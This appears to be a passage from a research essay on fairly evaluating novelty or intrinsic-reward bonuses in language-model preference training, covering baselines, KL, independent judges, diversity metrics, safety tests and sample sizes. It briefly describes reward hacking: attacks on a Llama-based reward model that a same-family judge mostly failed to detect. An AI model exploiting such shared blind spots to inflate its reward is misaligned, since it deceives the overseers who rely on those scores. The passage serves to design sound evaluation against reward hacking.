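A fair test would compare the summed reward with plain preference training that uses simpler ways to produce variety, such as a tuned sampling temperature and an entropy bonus with a tuned weight. The entropy comparison matters because, in small pilot runs for *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, an entropy bonus matched the novelty bonus, though it was less stable. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs and the same preference data.

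Comparing the methods at equal KL would show whether the bonus does more than let the policy drift further, but it isn't enough on its own. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several samples for a similar gain, and they advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. A policy can also move a long way from the reference model without changing its score or quality. *iADD* (2026), a paper on image models, compares diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. These comparisons would be a useful addition for language models, but an independent judge's score should replace the reward, since the training reward may be wrong.

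The judge should come from a different model family and should not have supplied the training preferences. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a reward model built on Llama, human judges found that 83% of the attacks had succeeded, but a large Llama judge found only 24%. The same Llama judge agreed with humans much more closely about the other two reward models. A likely explanation is that the judge and the Llama-based reward model share blind spots. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that checking where several judges disagree can't reveal an error they all share. People therefore have to do some of the judging. The curiosity-driven RLHF experiments had no human judgments of answer quality.

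Diversity needs an independent measure too. MoDA trains on distances between embeddings. A similar embedding measure rose by 265% on one set of open-ended prompts, but diversity rose by only 18% when measured by a separate classifier that predicts whether two answers differ in what they imply. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the larger figure. Human raters could count the distinct, accurate ideas in each set of answers, so that misspellings and invented facts don't count as variety.

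Throughout training, the developer should log R, I, KL, answer length and language separately, and send samples to the judge at regular intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks to human judgements. If the intrinsic reward is a diversity bonus, the safety tests should use many samples per prompt at the temperature users will get, because a single sample will usually miss a rare harmful answer.

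The test also needs enough comparisons and training runs. A win rate of 52% is two standard errors above chance only after about 2,500 comparisons, and several training runs per method are needed to separate the effect of the bonus from luck. Yang and colleagues found no work that evaluates the main intrinsic rewards for language models on a shared benchmark, so the test would be most useful if it included several of these rewards.
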